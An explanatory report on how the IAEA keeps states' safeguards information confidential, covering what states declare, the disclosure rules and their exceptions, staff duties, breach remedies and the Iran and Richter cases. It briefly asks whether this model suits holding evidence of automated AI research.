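# How the IAEA keeps states' nuclear information confidential, and whether it is a model for holding evidence of automated AI research

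## What states tell the IAEA and why they want it kept secret

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), known in the field as the Agency, is the intergovernmental body in Vienna that verifies the peaceful use of nuclear material, above all under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Its founding treaty, the Statute, entered into force on 29 July 1957. Article II of the Statute, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), commits the Agency to promote atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that the help it provides or supervises does not further any military purpose. The second commitment gave rise to safeguards, the measures by which the Agency checks that a state uses its nuclear material and plants as it has promised.

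IAEA safeguards depend on details of plants, stocks and plans that governments show to almost nobody else. Governments provide these details on the promise that the Agency will not disclose them.

In December 2025 the Agency had 181 member states and about 2,500 employees, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*. The employees form the Secretariat, which Rafael Grossi has led as Director General since December 2019. The Secretariat's Department of Safeguards includes the inspectors and the specialists in "state evaluation groups". IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that these groups evaluate all the safeguards information about a given state. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member governments, sits above the Secretariat. It meets five times a year, approves safeguards agreements and receives the Director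 General's reports. The difference between the two bodies matters greatly for secrecy, because the Board's members work for governments rather than the Agency, and some of those governments are rivals, suppliers or customers of the state whose plant is under discussion.

### Why states accept safeguards, and on what terms

Most states accept safeguards because a treaty obliges them to. Every NPT party without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the Agency, and the treaties that set up regional nuclear-weapon-free zones impose the same duty. The five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have no such obligation, but have voluntarily placed some of their civilian plants and material under safeguards. In other cases, the supplier and buyer of nuclear equipment ask the Agency to apply safeguards to what is sold. States also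 benefit from accepting safeguards, because a state that discloses its nuclear activities can more easily persuade its neighbours that it is not building a bomb.

The item-specific agreement is the oldest kind still in use. It follows INFCIRC/66 (an IAEA "information circular") and covers only the plants, material or equipment that it names. The Arms Control Association notes that India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, have put civil plants under safeguards through such agreements.

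The standard agreement for NPT members without nuclear weapons is a comprehensive safeguards agreement, modelled on INFCIRC/153, which covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities. The aim is to detect in good time any diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive.

The additional protocol, modelled on INFCIRC/540, supplements such an agreement. In 1992 the Board affirmed that the Agency must verify that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct, but a comprehensive agreement alone gave the Agency few ways to find what a state had left out. The model protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997, therefore extends the state's reporting to research, manufacturing, trade and whole sites, and gives inspectors wider access. With the protocol, the Agency's files came closer to covering a country's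 entire nuclear industry.

By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, and 144 of them also had additional protocols. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) records that Guinea and Somalia have since brought agreements and protocols into force, which should make the total 193. About half of the states under safeguards have rather little sensitive information to report. Ninety-nine of the 191 had a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the detailed procedures for states with little or no nuclear material.

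### What a state hands over about one enrichment plant

Enrichment plants are at the other extreme. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors. An enrichment plant raises that share, usually by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in thousands of centrifuges. The same type of machine can make ordinary reactor fuel, at 4 or 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapon material, at around 90 per cent, so the Agency puts more effort into checking enrichment than into most other steps of the fuel cycle.

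Suppose a state with a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol decides to build such a plant. *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), the IAEA's handbook for governments, is the main source for what follows.

The Agency may first learn of the plant from the state's ten-year plan. Under the protocol, a state submits its general plans for developing the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years, including planned research, once its own authorities have approved them. It updates them by 15 May each year.

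States also give the IAEA design information, which describes a plant's layout, equipment and material flows. The Agency needs this to plan its checks. The state must send a preliminary version as soon as it decides to build the plant or authorises construction, whichever is earlier. This version can be as short as a single line about the plant's type and size. The state sends drawings, process layouts and the exact location as the design matures. It then completes a long questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts, and again, for the plant as built, at least 180 days before the first nuclear material arrives.

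The questionnaire covers the plant's purpose, nominal capacity and address. It also covers the general layout of the equipment that handles nuclear material, the route the material takes, where the operator measures it, and the features relevant to containment and surveillance. The state must report any significant change to the plant as soon as the operator decides to make it, so the Agency can learn of an expansion well before the plant's customers or competitors do.

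Once the plant is running, the state sends the IAEA accounting reports based on the operator's ledgers. The operator keeps a ledger for each "material balance area", a zone of the plant for which it can measure everything that enters and leaves. The state reports changes in the inventory and, periodically, a balance for each zone. An entry might give the mass of some uranium, its chemical form and its enrichment, and these details can reveal a good deal.

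The reports might show that over a year the plant turned 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium into 108 tonnes enriched to 4.5 per cent and 892 tonnes depleted to 0.25 per cent. A textbook formula converts those figures into roughly 750,000 separative work units, the industry's measure of enrichment effort. Anyone who also knew that the plant runs 15,000 centrifuges could work out that each one delivers about 50 units a year. Enrichment companies guard that figure closely, and no single report contains it.

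The additional protocol requires the state to describe not only the nuclear process but every building on the site, including its use and, if the use does not make them obvious, its contents. The state must also provide a map showing the site's boundary, scale and orientation, with each building labelled to match its entry in the declaration. Buildings are included regardless of ownership, so a workshop rented by an unrelated company inside the boundary appears on the map too.

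States declare research even when it involves no nuclear material. If a government laboratory is testing a better centrifuge bearing, the state declares the work, its objective, who is doing it and where. For research that the government neither funds nor controls, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report, and only in a few fields, including enrichment. The state also declares any factory that makes centrifuge parts and the scale of its production, which the Agency compares with the country's domestic needs and reported exports.

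Within 60 days of the end of each quarter, the state reports what listed equipment it has exported, how much, when, and where the buyer intends to use it. The Agency may then ask the buyer's government to confirm the delivery. Because an export report contains information about another country's nuclear programme, a leak may harm that country more than the state that filed the report.

### What the Agency finds out for itself

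The state provides all of this information, but the Agency also gathers its own evidence. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Only the satellite work has grown much since 2023, when the IAEA counted 1,768 images, 1,376 cameras and about 26,000 seals.

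Samples of nuclear material let the IAEA check the operator's measurements. Environmental samples, typically dust that an inspector wipes from a surface, can show what people handled in a building years ago. The IAEA explains this to governments in its guidance and suggests that they may wish to declare a building's past uses voluntarily, since a sample that reveals them will lead to questions. Environmental samples may also reveal activities that the state itself did not know about.

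Camera images record what moved in a plant and when. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container or cabinet since the inspectors' last visit. Anyone with the money can buy the satellite images, but not the list of places the Agency chose to look at or its reasons for choosing them.

The analysts' conclusions about a state may be more sensitive than any of the information they are based on. For each state, the Department of Safeguards identifies the routes by which it could acquire material for a weapon and estimates how long each would take. In its 2025 report, the IAEA sorts the routes into near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) and long term (five years or more), and says that shorter routes get more frequent and intensive checks. A government does not supply this analysis and may dislike it, but it would probably dislike a hostile neighbour reading it even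 more.

### What disclosure could damage

Article 7 of the model additional protocol allows arrangements that limit what inspectors see to protect commercially sensitive information, to stop the spread of information useful for making weapons, or to meet safety and physical protection needs.

States' oldest recorded worry is commercial. The Agency's safeguards system of the 1960s, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), already singles out commercial and industrial secrets for protection. It also limits the Agency to the minimum information it needs to review a plant's design. The few companies that sell enrichment compete for long contracts. A rival that obtained an enrichment plant's file could work out how efficient its machines are, how much capacity is idle and when the next hall will open. The plant's operator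 would bear most of the loss, although the government signed the agreement and sent the file to the Agency.

A leak of weapons-relevant know-how is more awkward for the Agency than a leak of commercial secrets, because the Agency exists partly to slow the spread of nuclear weapons and the leak could speed it up. How much it would do so is debatable. The design questionnaire requires a general layout but not engineering drawings of a centrifuge rotor, so nobody could build a centrifuge from the questionnaire alone. But inspectors see more than the questionnaire contains, and knowing how machines are arranged in a working plant, or which firm makes a difficult part, might save a clandestine programme some expensive mistakes. The state that owns the secret also cannot simply accept this risk, as it could the risk of a commercial loss, because other countries would face the new weapon.

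States also worry about sabotage or attack. A labelled map of the site, a list of what each building holds and an up-to-date record of where the enriched uranium is kept could help someone plan a theft or choose targets. For most governments this was once a rather theoretical concern, but it no longer is. Israel attacked several of Iran's nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June, according to the Director General's report to the Board (IAEA, 2026). The attacks give any state that fears a similar strike a reason to hesitate before telling the Agency where its material is, which the Agency must know to do its work. They are not in themselves evidence that either country used anything from the Agency's files.

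The IAEA has dealt for decades with a problem similar to that of holding evidence of automated AI research, meaning AI development done by AI systems instead of people, so people looking for an institution to hold such evidence have turned to it. Its member states want assurance about one another's use of nuclear technology, which has both civil and military value, but none of them will publish its own secrets to get it. AI developers and their governments would be in much the same position if an international body asked them to show how much of their research now runs without people.

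## The rule against disclosure and its exceptions

The Agency has a legal duty of secrecy, which governments developed in stages over four decades. The earliest provision is Article VII.F of the 1956 Statute. As reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, it forbids the Director General and staff to disclose any industrial secret or other confidential information they learn through their official duties. It binds the people who work for the Agency but does not set out what the Agency itself may publish or pass on. Article VIII directs the Agency to collect the information that members volunteer about peaceful uses of atomic energy and make it available to others. Because the Agency was required to share this information, it needed a separate rule for what it learned through safeguards.

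### The rule in the safeguards agreements

INFCIRC/66, the model for item-specific agreements, contains a rule against disclosure in paragraphs 13 and 14 (reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book). Paragraph 13 requires the Agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". It lets staff share confidential information only with the Director General and colleagues whom the Director General has authorised to have it because of their safeguards duties.

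Paragraph 14 is much broader. It forbids the Agency to publish, or to communicate to any "State, organization or person", any information that it has obtained in connection with safeguards. Nobody has to show that the information is secret or that its release would do harm. The wording covers what the Agency finds out for itself, such as the result of a dust sample, as well as what the state has declared. There are three exceptions:

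- The Agency may give specific information about safeguards in a state to the Board, and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties, but only as far as the Agency's safeguards work requires.
- The Agency may publish summarised lists of the items under safeguards if the Board so decides.
- The Agency may publish additional information if the Board so decides and all the states directly concerned agree.

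The limit on what the Board may receive provides most of the protection against other governments. Because of it, a government with a seat on the Board is not entitled to browse the files. But the paragraph does not specify who decides how much the Board needs to know. In practice, much of that decision falls to the Director General, who writes the reports.

INFCIRC/66 and INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive agreements that dates from the early 1970s, become binding only when a state and the Agency write their provisions into an agreement. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 repeats, in nearly the same words, INFCIRC/66's duty to take every precaution, its ban on disclosure and its exception for the Board and staff. It is stricter about publication. The Agency may publish only summarised information about the nuclear material under safeguards, and only if the Board decides to and the states directly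 concerned agree. Under INFCIRC/66, the Board could publish a list of safeguarded items without asking the state.

Neither paragraph mentions giving a state information about itself, but other clauses require it. Under paragraph 90 of INFCIRC/153, the Agency reports the results of inspections, and the conclusions it has drawn from them, to the inspected state. Under Article 10 of the additional protocol, the Agency must tell the state about its activities under the protocol within 60 days and, if it had raised a question with the state, pass on the results within 30 days of establishing them.

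### Article 15 and the regime of 1997

Paragraph 5 gave the Agency a duty of confidentiality and let it decide how to fulfil that duty. Governments became less comfortable with this in 1996, when a committee of the Board began to negotiate the additional protocol and they could see how much more they would have to declare. Their delegates were worried about the additional information rather than any past leak. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), who reconstruct the negotiation from the committee's records in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, knew of no case in which the Agency had broken its duty, and Spain's delegate told the committee in 1996 that confidentiality had never been a problem.

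The Secretariat's first two drafts of the protocol had no article on confidentiality. After Mexico asked for one, the third draft included a single sentence requiring a "stringent regime". Japan objected that the sentence provided no mechanism, and pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an annex on confidentiality. The Secretariat agreed that the article needed more detail, but argued against writing practical measures into a treaty because it would have to keep improving them.

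Several delegations wanted outside enforcement. Germany proposed that every member state treat a breach by an Agency employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws. Spain wanted the protocol to spell out the Agency's responsibility if it failed to keep a secret. South Korea proposed an independent commission, made up of a few states, to monitor the regime and check that inspectors followed the rules. Japan made a milder proposal, which listed what the regime must contain and required the Board to approve the regime and receive an annual report on it.

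Article 15 largely follows Japan's proposal. It obliges the Agency to maintain a stringent regime that effectively protects commercial, technological and industrial secrets, along with other confidential information, against disclosure. The regime must include:

- general principles for handling confidential information, and measures to put them into effect;
- conditions of staff employment that relate to protecting it;
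- procedures for breaches and alleged breaches of confidentiality.

The article requires the Board to approve the regime and review it "periodically", but sets no interval. The final text includes neither the annual report proposed by Japan nor the commission proposed by South Korea, so the Board is the only outside check on the regime.

Britain wanted the article to cover only information that the Agency obtains under the protocol. Germany, Iran, the United States, Turkey and Nigeria insisted that it cover all information, so that a single standard would apply to old and new information. They won, so the regime also protects what the Agency learns about states that have never signed a protocol.

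The ban on disclosure in paragraph 5 still applies alongside Article 15. Under Article 1 of the model protocol, the provisions of the state's safeguards agreement also apply to the protocol where they are relevant and compatible with it. An inspector's notes from a visit under the protocol are therefore subject to the same ban, with the same exceptions, as an accounting report.

The Secretariat submitted a paper describing the regime, GOV/2897, to the Board on 13 February 1997, before the model protocol was finished. In March the Board "generally" endorsed the regime, but asked the Secretariat to consider members' suggestions and write a supplement. The Board approved the model protocol on 15 May, before the supplement existed. In a press release that month, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the Agency acknowledged that some of the new measures were potentially sensitive and announced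 that it was updating its regime. The supplement, GOV/2959, followed on 14 November, and the Board approved it in December. In August 2025 the IAEA described the current regime as GOV/2897 together with the measures in the annex to GOV/2959.

An official of the Agency's legal office outlined GOV/2959 to a committee of the General Conference, the yearly assembly of all member states, according to the IAEA's *Committee of the Whole Record of the Second Meeting* (2023). GOV/2959 has the three parts that Article 15 requires, and the part on employment includes a confidentiality undertaking that all staff and contractors sign. It also refers to a separate Secretariat notice, SEC/NOT/956, for staff procedures for handling the information. The Board thus approved the general rules, while much of the detail is in the Secretariat's own notice, which is roughly the division the Secretariat had asked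 for in 1996.

There is little public record of reviews of the regime. Rosenthal and colleagues list three later papers to the Board about it, dated November 1998, May 1999 and February 2002, the last of which was a progress report. Such papers go to member governments, and the public sees them only if someone releases or leaks them. Outsiders rely mainly on the few paragraphs about information security in the Director General's yearly report to the General Conference. In the August 2025 report, those paragraphs mention the Board's approval of the regime in 1997 and discuss cyber-attacks, staff training and access to the building, but they do not mention any later review by the Board.

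### What governments have asked for since

Iran raised the lack of reviews at the General Conference in September 2023. Its delegate proposed that the annual safeguards resolution stress the importance of a "transparent and effective procedure" for protecting classified safeguards information. He also complained that the Secretariat had not answered his requests for details. Russia supported the idea in principle. Sweden and France called it redundant, and Germany's delegate saw no reason to question the Secretariat's procedures. The Iranian delegate then asked whether the Agency had a confidentiality regime at all and, if so, why it was so opaque.

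This question prompted the legal office to describe GOV/2959. Russia pointed out that, according to the same paper, the Board had asked the Director General to keep reviewing and updating the procedures. Iran's delegate replied that those reviews were long overdue, and doubted that rules from 1997 still suited the technology of 2023. The Secretariat's director for concepts and planning answered that the regime's architecture did not need updating because it concerned the flow of information, which had not changed. He added that the Secretariat was constantly improving its technical defences.

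Iran was not a neutral critic, because it had its own long-running dispute with the Agency over leaks. The director's answer is also reasonable, since a rule about who may see a document need not change just because the document is now electronic. But the answer does not address Article 15, which requires the Board to hold periodic reviews whether or not the Secretariat thinks anything needs changing, and the director did not say when the last review took place.

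The IAEA General Conference's resolution of September 2024 urges the Director General to "exercise the highest vigilance" in protecting classified safeguards information. It also recalls the Board's request that the Director General keep reviewing the procedure and report periodically to the Board, so that member states can give their views on how the regime is working. Its preamble stresses the principle of confidentiality for all information related to safeguards and asks the Secretariat to continue communicating with states about it. The resolution does not describe any review as overdue, and neither passage uses Iran's word "transparent".

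Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 restricts disclosure but does not expressly restrict how the Agency uses information internally. In 2014, during a debate about how the Agency evaluates whole states, the Secretariat gave an assurance that it uses safeguards-relevant information only to implement safeguards under the agreement with the state concerned. The resolution also welcomes that assurance. Such a welcome is weaker than a clause in an agreement, because under Article V of the Statute the General Conference can discuss such matters and make recommendations, while the Board carries out the Agency's functions.

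### The duty to report non-compliance

Article XII.C of the Statute, by contrast, requires disclosure of non-compliance. Inspectors must report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to remedy it. The Board must also report the non-compliance to all members of the Agency and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The article does not require the state's consent for these reports or make an exception for confidential information.

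States accept the Agency's duty to report breaches in the same agreements that promise them secrecy. Paragraph 18 of INFCIRC/66 cites Article XII.C of the Statute. Paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153 allows the Board to make the same reports even without proof of a breach, if it finds that the Agency cannot verify that nuclear material has not gone into weapons. Article III.B.4 of the Statute sets a still lower threshold, requiring the Agency to notify the Security Council when its work raises questions within the Council's competence, which covers threats to international peace.

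The Board's duty to report non-compliance is compatible in principle with the Agency's duty of confidentiality. The report needs enough facts to explain what the state did wrong, but not the state's whole file. A state in breach can therefore still object if the Agency circulates the layout of an unrelated plant. However, Article XII.C does not specify how much detail the explanation may include, and the Board, which makes the accusation, also decides this.

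Iran is the current example. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 but did not report it to the Security Council until 9 September 2026. This was the first such report on Iran in 20 years, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The finding concerned Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Much of the evidence was therefore information the Agency had gathered itself.

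*NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a UK government statement to the Board, describes reporting as a "statutory" obligation that the Board deferred in June 2025, September 2025 and March 2026 to give Iran time to change course. The Board also made no report in November 2025. Article XII.C sets no deadline, and the Board has evidently concluded that it may choose when to report. A state whose confidential information is held by the IAEA may therefore get more than a year to settle the matter, but it cannot predict when the Board will report the information or what else will be happening in the world at the time.

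The resolution of September 2026 passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions and Russia, China and Niger voting against. It asked the Director General to report it and earlier resolutions to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. According to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), the package also included the Director General's latest report on Iran, and Tehran rejected the legal basis of the decision.

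Decisions of this kind need only a simple majority of the Board members present and voting. The Board can therefore send an account of a state's alleged breaches to nearly every government in the world over that state's objections, even though it needs the state's agreement to publish a harmless summary of its nuclear material.

The four governments that proposed the resolution (the United States, Britain, France and Germany) also asked the Board to "de-restrict" its text, which means lifting the marking that keeps a paper from general circulation (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). The Board had already derestricted a resolution on Iran at its meeting of 20 November 2025, according to a note on the published text (IAEA, 2025). Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 does not mention derestriction, and it allows safeguards information to be published only in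 summary and with the state's agreement. Derestricting a resolution that contains only the Board's opinions raises no problem, but a resolution that repeats specific safeguards information is harder to reconcile with that rule.

In its November resolution, the Board also restored the Director General's reporting required by earlier Security Council resolutions on Iran, which had come back into force on 28 September 2025. Information about Iran can therefore reach the Council at the Council's own request, as well as when the Board has found a breach.

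### Who may see one figure

The enrichment plant described earlier can produce about 750,000 separative work units a year. Suppose that its government enters this figure as the plant's nominal capacity in the design questionnaire, under a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. The rule binds the Agency and not the state, so the government can publish the figure tomorrow if it likes. If it does not, the position is roughly this:

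| Who wants the figure | May the Agency give it to them? | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and analysts who work on the plant | Yes | They need it for their safeguards duties |
| An Agency economist who studies the uranium market | No | The economist is on the staff, but has no safeguards duties |
| The Board | Only if the Agency cannot do its safeguards work without telling it | The "extent necessary" limit in paragraph 5 |
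| A government that buys fuel from the plant | No | Paragraph 5 bars disclosure to any state |
| A rival company or a journalist | No | Paragraph 5 bars disclosure to any organisation or person |
| The Security Council, the General Assembly and all Agency members | Only as part of a report on non-compliance, or of a notification to the Council | Articles XII.C and III.B.4 of the Statute |

The exception for published summaries does little to help the journalist, because it covers summarised information about nuclear material, and a plant's capacity is a fact about its machines. Under an agreement that follows INFCIRC/66, the Board could publish the figure as "additional information" if the states directly concerned consented. INFCIRC/153 has no equivalent provision, although a government willing to consent could release the figure itself.

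In an ordinary year, the figure should not go beyond the safeguards staff. The Board needs to know whether the Agency found any sign of diversion, which does not require knowing each plant's capacity. In 2010, Rosenthal and colleagues reported that the Board's annual safeguards report gave only general results on the additional protocol, and none for individual states.

Now suppose inspectors count 18,000 centrifuges in the plant instead of the expected 15,000. At 50 units per machine, that is enough for about 900,000 units a year. If the state cannot explain the difference, the Director General will probably have to tell the Board, and can hardly do so without giving both numbers. The 35 governments on the Board may then lawfully see the figure, and in practice more do, because Board papers circulate to all member governments. If the Board decides the extra machines amount to non-compliance,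 the figure can go to the Security Council and the General Assembly as part of the explanation. None of these steps requires the state's consent.

Figures about Iran have also become public. In its coverage of the Board's resolution of November 2025, the Bangladeshi news agency UNB reported, citing the IAEA, that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. For a state with no open safeguards questions, the size and enrichment of its uranium stock normally stay in accounting reports that only safeguards staff read.

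## What inspectors and other staff are bound to, and what follows a breach

The safeguards agreements bind the Agency as an organisation to secrecy, while the Statute and employment contracts bind the people who see the information.

Besides banning disclosure, Article VII.F of the Statute forbids the Director General and staff to seek or receive instructions from any source outside the Agency. In return, member states promise not to try to influence them. An inspector who tells their own government what they saw in a foreign plant breaks the secrecy rule. If the government asked them to look, the inspector has also broken the rule on instructions, and the government has broken its promise. The next paragraph, as reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, defines "staff" to include guards.

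### The terms of employment

The Statute leaves detailed conditions of employment to the Board, which sets them out in the Staff Regulations. *The Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (IAEA, 1975) contains the text as amended to September 1975, but the Board can amend the regulations, so today's wording may differ.

Regulation 1.06 goes further than the Statute, which protects industrial secrets and "other confidential information" and so leaves room to argue about what is confidential. The regulation covers anything staff know because of their position that has not become public. They may not pass it to any person or government except in the course of their duties or with the Director General's authorisation. They may not use it for private gain, and they need the Director General's written approval to publish anything based on it. An inspector who wanted to publish a technical paper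 about the layout of centrifuge halls would need that approval even if the paper named no plant.

These duties continue after a person leaves the Agency. This matters more than at most employers, because the Agency normally limits professional staff to seven years, and some then return to work for the nuclear authorities of their own countries. A former inspector may also take a job with an enrichment company whose competitor they used to inspect. The 1975 text allows this, though it forbids them from disclosing what they learned or profiting from it.

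All staff also swear or declare that they will work with "loyalty, discretion and conscience" and take no instructions from governments. The Director General does this publicly before the General Conference. The oath does not mention secrets, but staff and contractors sign a more specific confidentiality undertaking, described in GOV/2959.

### Experts, consultants and outside laboratories

Some people who work on safeguards are on loan from another employer, which may well be a government. The 1975 regulations allow the Director General to appoint staff this way, "on a secondment basis". A seconded person who works full time under a contract that applies the regulations has the same duties as other staff. But they may still belong to their home employer's pension scheme, with the Agency reimbursing the cost, and may expect to return to their old job. That position makes it harder for them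 to follow the rule against outside instructions, and harder for the Agency to notice a breach.

Experts whom governments pay directly count as members of the Secretariat only if the Director General has appointed them to full-time duties and their contract makes them subject to the regulations. Otherwise, their duty of secrecy has to come from the contract and the undertaking they sign. Consultants, whom the Agency may engage for a fixed period or a single task, are also bound to secrecy only by their contract and undertaking. The Director General can end a consultant's appointment at any time in the Agency's interest, but the disciplinary rules apply only to staff members.

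The Director General has even less control over analysts in national laboratories. The Agency sends some of its environmental samples to laboratories in member states, where the analysts work for the laboratory and often, through it, for a government. If a laboratory leaks information, the Agency can stop sending it samples, but it cannot dismiss the analyst.

These arrangements also fit awkwardly with paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, because its exception for people who need the information covers "Agency staff members" and does not mention consultants or laboratories. The Agency can comply by giving outsiders a sample without naming the state it came from. It is harder to see how a consultant could help evaluate a state without learning which one it was.

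### A state's right to refuse an inspector

States have a say in who inspects them. Under paragraph 9 of INFCIRC/153, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, the Agency needs a state's consent before it designates an inspector there. The Director General sends the state the person's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to say whether it accepts. If it objects, the Agency must propose someone else. A state can also object later, even to an inspector it has accepted for years.

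Under Article 11 of the additional protocol, a state can no longer block an inspector by not replying. Once the Director General notifies the state that the Board has approved an official as an inspector, the official counts as designated unless the state rejects them within three months. Neither text requires the state to give a reason for refusing, so a state that suspects an inspector of spying, as Iran has said it does, can still reject them without proving it.

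States have used this right to exclude whole nationalities. Roger Richter, an American who had just resigned as an inspector, testified in June 1981 that only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had carried out inspections in Iraq since 1976 (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *The Israeli Air Strike*, 1981). Iraq had recently accepted a French inspector, who had not yet made a visit. Richter said countries used this veto regularly.

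Richter complained that an inspector from a country friendly to Iraq would have to consider how an adverse finding might affect relations between the two governments. Article VII.F forbids inspectors to work for their governments, but a state that screens inspectors by nationality presumably does not trust that rule. By choosing nationals of friendly countries, it lowers the risk that its secrets will reach an enemy, and it may also get a gentler inspection.

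A state can reject an individual inspector with almost no consequences. But if its repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General refers the matter to the Board for "appropriate action", which the agreement does not define. The Board can call on the state to take any step that is essential and urgent for verification, and can ultimately report it to the Security Council.

The right also covers only inspectors. Neither INFCIRC/153 nor the protocol gives a state a say in which analysts in Vienna read its file, although an analyst may see more of the state's information in a week than an inspector sees on a visit.

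### From complaint to remedy

Suppose a rival company's sales presentation includes the enrichment plant's capacity of 750,000 separative work units, and the plant's government complains to the Agency. Article 15 of the protocol requires the Agency to have a procedure for such cases, but the procedure is not public. The 1975 regulations do not name an investigator, set a deadline or give the complaining state a right to see the findings.

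An investigator must first find out where the figure came from. The operator, its suppliers and the government all had it before the Agency did. If the Director General had reported it to the Board, dozens of governments would have it too. The best evidence about the Agency's staff may be access records that the Agency itself holds.

If the evidence points to an employee, Regulation 11.01 lets the Director General impose whatever disciplinary measures he or she thinks appropriate, including summary dismissal for serious misconduct. An employee who is summarily dismissed gets no notice, termination indemnity or repatriation grant. Under the 1975 scales, the indemnity was worth up to nine months' base salary and the grant up to 28 weeks' pay. The employee can appeal, first through an internal process that includes staff representatives and then to an independent tribunal. The regulations give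 the injured state no part in either appeal.

A rival company might pay far more for a competitor's secrets than an inspector would lose through dismissal. The deterrent is even weaker for people who have already left, because their duty of secrecy continues but the Agency can discipline only current staff. A seconded official whom the Agency dismisses may return to the government that wanted the information.

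Inspectors' legal immunity is an obstacle to prosecuting them for a breach. According to Rockwood's *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (2013), they are immune from legal process for anything they say, write or do in their official capacity. While on a mission, they are also immune from arrest, even for private acts. Nobody may seize their baggage, and their papers are inviolable. All safeguards agreements include these protections, and the Agency expects the countries inspectors travel through to honor them too.

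Because inspectors have immunity, a state that suspects a departing inspector of carrying a stolen drawing cannot lawfully search for it. This is a disadvantage for the state, but removing immunity would be worse for safeguards, because a government with something to hide could then confiscate an inspector's evidence by accusing the inspector of espionage.

A prosecutor could argue that immunity from legal process does not cover selling a secret, since that is hardly an official act. But the question goes first to the Director General. Under Regulation 1.10, a staff member must report any case in which immunity arises, and the Director General decides whether to waive it, consulting the Board where appropriate. If the Director General is the suspect, the Board decides. The decision therefore usually falls to the head of the organisation that the injured state may blame.

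A waiver also achieves nothing unless some country's law makes the disclosure a crime. Germany's 1996 proposal to rely on members' own secrecy laws would have addressed this, but Article 15 does not include it. The injured state may not want a trial anyway, because the evidence could reveal more about the plant than the leak did.

Although the breach procedure is secret, the state has remedies against the Agency itself. Under INFCIRC/153, it can demand consultations and then ask the Board to consider the question, and it has the right to take part in the Board's discussion. If that fails, it can go to arbitration. The state and the Agency each appoint one arbitrator, and those two elect a chairman. If either side delays for more than 30 days, the other can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment. The tribunal's decisions bind both parties.

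Paragraph 17 adds that international law governs claims for damage caused by implementing safeguards, except damage from nuclear accidents. Lost enrichment contracts could plausibly count as such damage. But the state would have to prove that the leak came from the Agency, that the Agency was responsible for what its employee did, and that the plant lost business because of the leak. A claim over a theft by hackers would be harder still to prove, because the Agency would not have communicated the information to anyone. The state would have to show that the Agency had failed to "take every precaution".

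The company that runs the plant is not a party to the agreement, so it has to persuade its government to bring the claim. The government also cannot safely halt inspections during a dispute, because the Board can still demand urgent action from it.

### The inspector who testified

Richter's case shows how little power the Agency has over someone who decides to talk. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. Richter, who had recently accepted a five-year extension of his contract, resigned on 16 June and testified in the Senate on 19 June. He described the design information that Iraq had given the Agency and what that information left out, and mentioned 100 tonnes of uranium concentrate that Portugal had reported shipping to Iraq. On 18 June, a senator had presented internal Agency documents to the committee, according to JTA's *Cranston Presents IAEA Documents Showing Iraq Could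 Have Produced Up to Three*.

Richter had also reported to his own government while he was still an inspector. A State Department spokesman admitted that the department had received a report from him the year before, warning the US mission to the Agency that Iraq planned to build a nuclear weapon (JTA, *Likelihood Emerges State Dept. May Never Report on Review of U.S. Arms*). Unless the Director General had authorised it, that report looks like a plain breach of Regulation 1.06, and so does much of the testimony.

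Richter believed that the safeguards in Iraq would miss a weapons programme and that the public ought to know. The 1975 regulations make no exception for an employee who thinks the Agency is failing at its job. The procedure for reporting non-compliance applies to states, but Richter's complaint was largely about the Agency.

A rebuttal printed with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearings disputed several of Richter's claims. He had implied, for example, that the agreement allowed only three inspections a year. The rebuttal put the limit at 50 person-days a year for each of the two French-supplied reactors, with further inspections possible. In correcting the leak, it also made more of Iraq's safeguards information public, by confirming the main features of his account of how inspectors checked the reactor fuel and by adding that Iraq held less than a significant quantity of highly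 enriched uranium.

The Agency reasoned similarly in an article on the attack, saying it could go beyond its "very tight rules" on safeguards information because many details about the reactor had already appeared in print. Regulation 1.06 releases staff from secrecy once information is public, but paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, which binds the Agency itself, contains no such exception.

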